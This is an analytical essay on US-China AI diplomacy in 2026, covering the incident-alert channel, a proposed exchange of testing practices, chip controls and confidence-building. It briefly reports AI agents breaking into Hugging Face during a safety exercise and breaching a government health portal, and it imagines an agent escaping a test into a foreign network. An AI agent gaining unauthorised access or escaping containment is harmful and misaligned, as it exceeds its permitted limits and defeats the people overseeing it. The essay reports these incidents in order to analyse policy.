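Comparing test methods is in some ways easier for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. To compare yield measurements, scientists had to set off a large bomb, at great expense and some risk to its secrets. Comparing AI tests on a published model costs little more than the computing time. This is more like the chemical explosions of 1987 than the Joint Verification Experiment, because it helps to calibrate the tests without exposing a secret model.

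## Methods exchange between the United States and China

On 10 November 2026, nine days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent announced an exchange of AI testing practices. In early December it was still only an American expectation, and no public report showed that it had begun, though it may have started quietly, because newspapers rarely cover technical talks. The two governments have discussed AI on and off since 2024, but in the same period they have taken steps against each other with far heavier consequences than talks.

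### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side described how it saw the risks. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

The fact that the governments met only once counts slightly against a sceptic's assumption that talks have no downside, since governments would then have little reason to stop. The sceptic could answer that the talks also achieved nothing, so even the small effort of arranging another round was not worthwhile.

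Scientists have met more regularly. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for developers to show that their systems stay within such limits, and for research into verification. They were discussing danger thresholds two years before either government spoke of exchanging a handbook. It helped that they had no state secrets to protect and could not commit anyone else to what they signed.

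Official talks revived when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China then confirmed a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), which noted that both countries worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent declared the dialogue established on 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. He also proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. China's official news agency covered the AI part of the meeting in a single sentence, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reprinted.

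Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their texts were almost identical but named the technology differently. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing respected the American wording, which falls short of adopting it. The White House had therefore announced an agreement on vocabulary that the Chinese text did not reflect. This is a reason for caution about any agreement that only one side has described, and so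 far Bessent is the only official to have described the exchange of testing practices.

### The incident channel

It is also unclear how firm the agreement on the channel is. On 3 October, a week after both governments announced it, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described it as an American proposal. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, whose scope and operation were unclear.

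Recent incidents explain the interest in having the two governments alert each other. In July, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger for an alert would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

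A working incident-reporting channel would go further than an exchange of methods, because incident reports contain findings. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had escaped from a test and entered a Chinese network, it would reveal what one of its systems could do and admit that its safeguards had failed. A government with a secret offensive programme would risk more by reporting an incident than one without. It could also stay silent, and the other side might never know that it had broken its promise to report. The most informative report would therefore concern an incident that the rival could not have discovered.

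### What Shenzhen produced

In his speech on 10 November, Bessent mentioned testing practices in the same sentence as practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, which aimed to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. He made no commitment to limit the technology, according to *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal.

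Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. The Reuters report of that interview, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention testing. No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said that AI must remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat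 algoritmus*, a Czech report. It adds that Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands.

The table separates what one side said from what both sides announced and what they had done by early December.

| Subject | What American officials said | What both governments announced | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | The next meeting could take place about two months after 20 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with a further exchange by November | Officials discussed AI on 20 September, and the presidents did on 19 November; no report of a separate meeting of experts |
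| Incident channel | Washington proposed it | Both would set one up | No report that it is working |
| Testing practices | Bessent expected an exchange | Nothing | No report of an exchange |
| Military AI | The presidents agreed to keep humans involved | Nothing in writing | No rules and no method of checking |
| "Minimum guardrails" | The presidents favoured them | Nothing | No definition |

The US-China Board of Trade shows how slowly such arrangements start. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create it to negotiate tariff cuts. The White House said in September that the board was operating, but it first met on 13 November, by video, six months after the agreement. If the AI dialogue, announced in September, takes as long, its first proper session will be in late March 2027. The silence so far is therefore weak evidence that the exchange will never happen.

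### What each government says it wants

American officials want to stay ahead of China in AI while working with it to manage the technology's dangers. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" in the race, and that the understanding about military decisions had nothing to do with competition. He also called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence against them was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier.

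Trump's statements are harder to reconcile, and a Chinese official could learn little about American intentions from them. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because they were behind, and that the two leaders had not spent much time on the subject, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". On the way home he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

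China's public position is steadier and vaguer. In Washington, Xi said that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he made a similar call in Shenzhen for more communication and coordination against safety risks. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, replied to Bessent's speech that cooperation might not solve every problem but that no problem could be solved without it. None of these remarks mentions testing. However, the 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of official guidelines, lists loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of AI. The two governments therefore share at least some of the fears that would make each want the other's tests to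 work.

The clearest disagreement is about whether AI safety can be kept separate from chips. Washington left export controls out of its September proposal for an alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up, and it brought up American restrictions in Geneva in 2024. But its account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, even though Washington had tightened its controls three days earlier. For now, Beijing seems willing to talk about safety without concessions on chips.

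Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the omission was unsurprising because Beijing was concentrating on the overall direction of the relationship. In his view, China's restraint reflects its wish for stable relations with Trump more than its position on AI. Beijing could drop that restraint if the wish weakened.

### Confidence-building and its doubters

Several analysts see the talks as a confidence-building measure, a limited step meant to reduce misunderstanding. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an alert system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only to recognise that they are vulnerable to the same things. Agreed contacts and procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the September meeting was a success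 because the two sides had committed to keep talking, but said that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

Chen and Sun might both be right, because an alert system needs little trust while talks on harder subjects need more. Chen mentioned turning AI into a weapon and copying models as subjects for later meetings. Sharing testing practices falls somewhere between an alert system and these harder subjects. If Chen is right about the harder subjects, the two countries could begin exchanging general practices soon, but exchanging tests for offensive cyber abilities would have to wait until they trusted each other more.

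Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, called the alert system an easily achievable confidence-building measure but questioned whether anyone would use it. He expected little change in the competition itself and noted that the arrangement left out private companies.

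The record of earlier channels supports Harjani's doubt. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. China has also suspended talks to punish Washington, as it did in July 2024 with consultations on nuclear arms control, over American arms sales to Taiwan. Meetings to share methods would face the same risk, and because they would be of little immediate use to either government, either could cancel one to show anger without losing much.

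Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the realistic short-term goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no major breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Her view is the most cautious form of the stepping-stone view, and it is hard to disprove because almost any small agreement could turn out to be a foundation.

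In Shenzhen, Trump offered a different basis for confidence, telling Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. That trust is personal and would lapse when either man left office. Sun told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents, which seems a more useful standard for judging an exchange of methods.

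### What the expensive acts reveal

While the two governments were arranging these talks, they were also taking more consequential actions against each other. In the weeks before the Beijing summit in May, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless.

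The alleged method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions, without needing to steal its weights. Joint tests among friendly institutes showed that testers often need each other's full logs to explain why their scores differ, and logs from a leading American model would be good material for distillation. An official who believed the accusation would refuse to send the logs. The two sides could avoid the problem by comparing logs from a published model, but the accusation makes them less likely to ever move on to unreleased ones.

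On 16 November the Commerce Department also announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

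Beijing can probably learn more about American priorities from the chip rule than from any offer of best practices. The rule could reduce American chip companies' sales and weaken goodwill toward the United States in five other countries, and Washington accepted those risks during a summit. But Beijing may not be able to tell from the rule whether Washington is trustworthy, because an American government that merely feared Chinese military AI would restrict chips, and so would one that hoped to dominate China.

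Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 0.4 chance that Washington is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy Washington would tighten chip controls with probability 0.6 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.9. After Washington tightens the controls, Beijing's estimate falls to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.54), or about 0.31. If Washington then shares testing methods, and a trustworthy government is 1.5 times as likely to do that as an untrustworthy one, the estimate returns to 0.4. In this example, a fairly informative exchange would only offset the effect of the tighter controls. If the two types were equally likely to share, which seems more realistic for best practices, the estimate would stay at 0.31.

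Washington could read Chinese conduct in the same way. If American officials are right about distillation, Beijing tolerated the copying while negotiating about safety, as an untrustworthy government would. A trustworthy government might also have tolerated it, perhaps because it saw distillation as ordinary competition or did not control the firms closely. Washington already has its own intelligence on the matter, so a Chinese document on testing would probably not change its opinion.

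Restraint can also be a signal, though the examples so far are weak. The United States still lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few, as China tries to build its own chips. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher limits, and on the day of the November announcement he told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". The Commerce Department published its rule that day anyway. Bessent had complained about the department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips, so the timing may reflect quarrels inside the administration more than any message to Xi, and Beijing could easily confuse the two.

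Each side's military plans also give the other a reason to doubt that the understanding on human control will hold in a war, though neither plan breaks a promise to keep humans involved. Five days after the September summit, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

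### Predictions for 2027

The stepping-stone view and the sceptical view lead to different expectations for the year to December 2027, but they agree on more than their supporters might think. The entries below are inferences from the two arguments.

| Possible event | Stepping-stone view | Sceptical view | The record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides exchange written testing practices | Likely | Also likely, because it costs little | No report of it |
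| Each names a technical body to run the exchange | Likely | Possible, and not very informative | No announcement |
| They run one test on the same published model and compare logs | Likely within the year or soon after | Unlikely, or once for show | No public proposal |
| Talks on methods continue through a serious crisis | Likely, because officials on both sides have come to value them | Unlikely, because cancelling them is an easy punishment | AI talks have outlasted smaller quarrels |
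| One side volunteers a damaging finding or incident | Possible, probably after 2027 | Very unlikely | No report of one |
| Washington eases chip controls because of the talks | Not expected so soon | Not expected | Washington tightened them |

The start of the exchange would not settle much, since the sceptic expects governments to do things that require almost no sacrifice. The sceptic might have to explain a long delay, though. If neither side had sent the other a handbook by the end of 2027, sharing one would seem to require more sacrifice than the argument assumes, or the benefits would seem close to zero.

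Naming a technical body would matter mainly because the later steps depend on it. The obvious American choice is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests Chinese models. Several Chinese institutions do similar work, so Beijing would have to decide which would represent the government. That choice could show whether it wanted testers who understood the work or diplomats who could keep the talks general.

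Whether the United States and China run a joint test on a published model would better distinguish the two views. Institutes from friendly countries ran one within months of founding their network. If Washington and Beijing discussed methods for a year without running one, that would count heavily against the stepping-stone view, because a joint test is the step we should most expect if that view is right.

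The record bears most directly on whether the talks can survive a crisis. Twelve days after the American agencies accused the six Chinese firms, He Lifeng met Bessent in New York and discussed AI with him. Three days after the new chip rule, Xi met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI safety. Neither quarrel ended the talks. But both governments had other reasons to keep meeting, including a trade truce that runs out on 10 January 2027 and proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI talks may have survived because they were part of a larger negotiation that neither side wanted to lose.

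A harder test would be a crisis that stopped the presidents from meeting, most plausibly over Taiwan, which Xi raised again in Shenzhen. If testers from both countries were still exchanging methods a month into the crisis, the sceptic would have to explain why two hostile governments had protected an exchange of supposedly little value. If Beijing cancelled the talks in the first week, as it did with the arms control consultations in 2024, the stepping-stone view would lose its best argument for starting early, which is that the working relationship would be there when the governments needed it.
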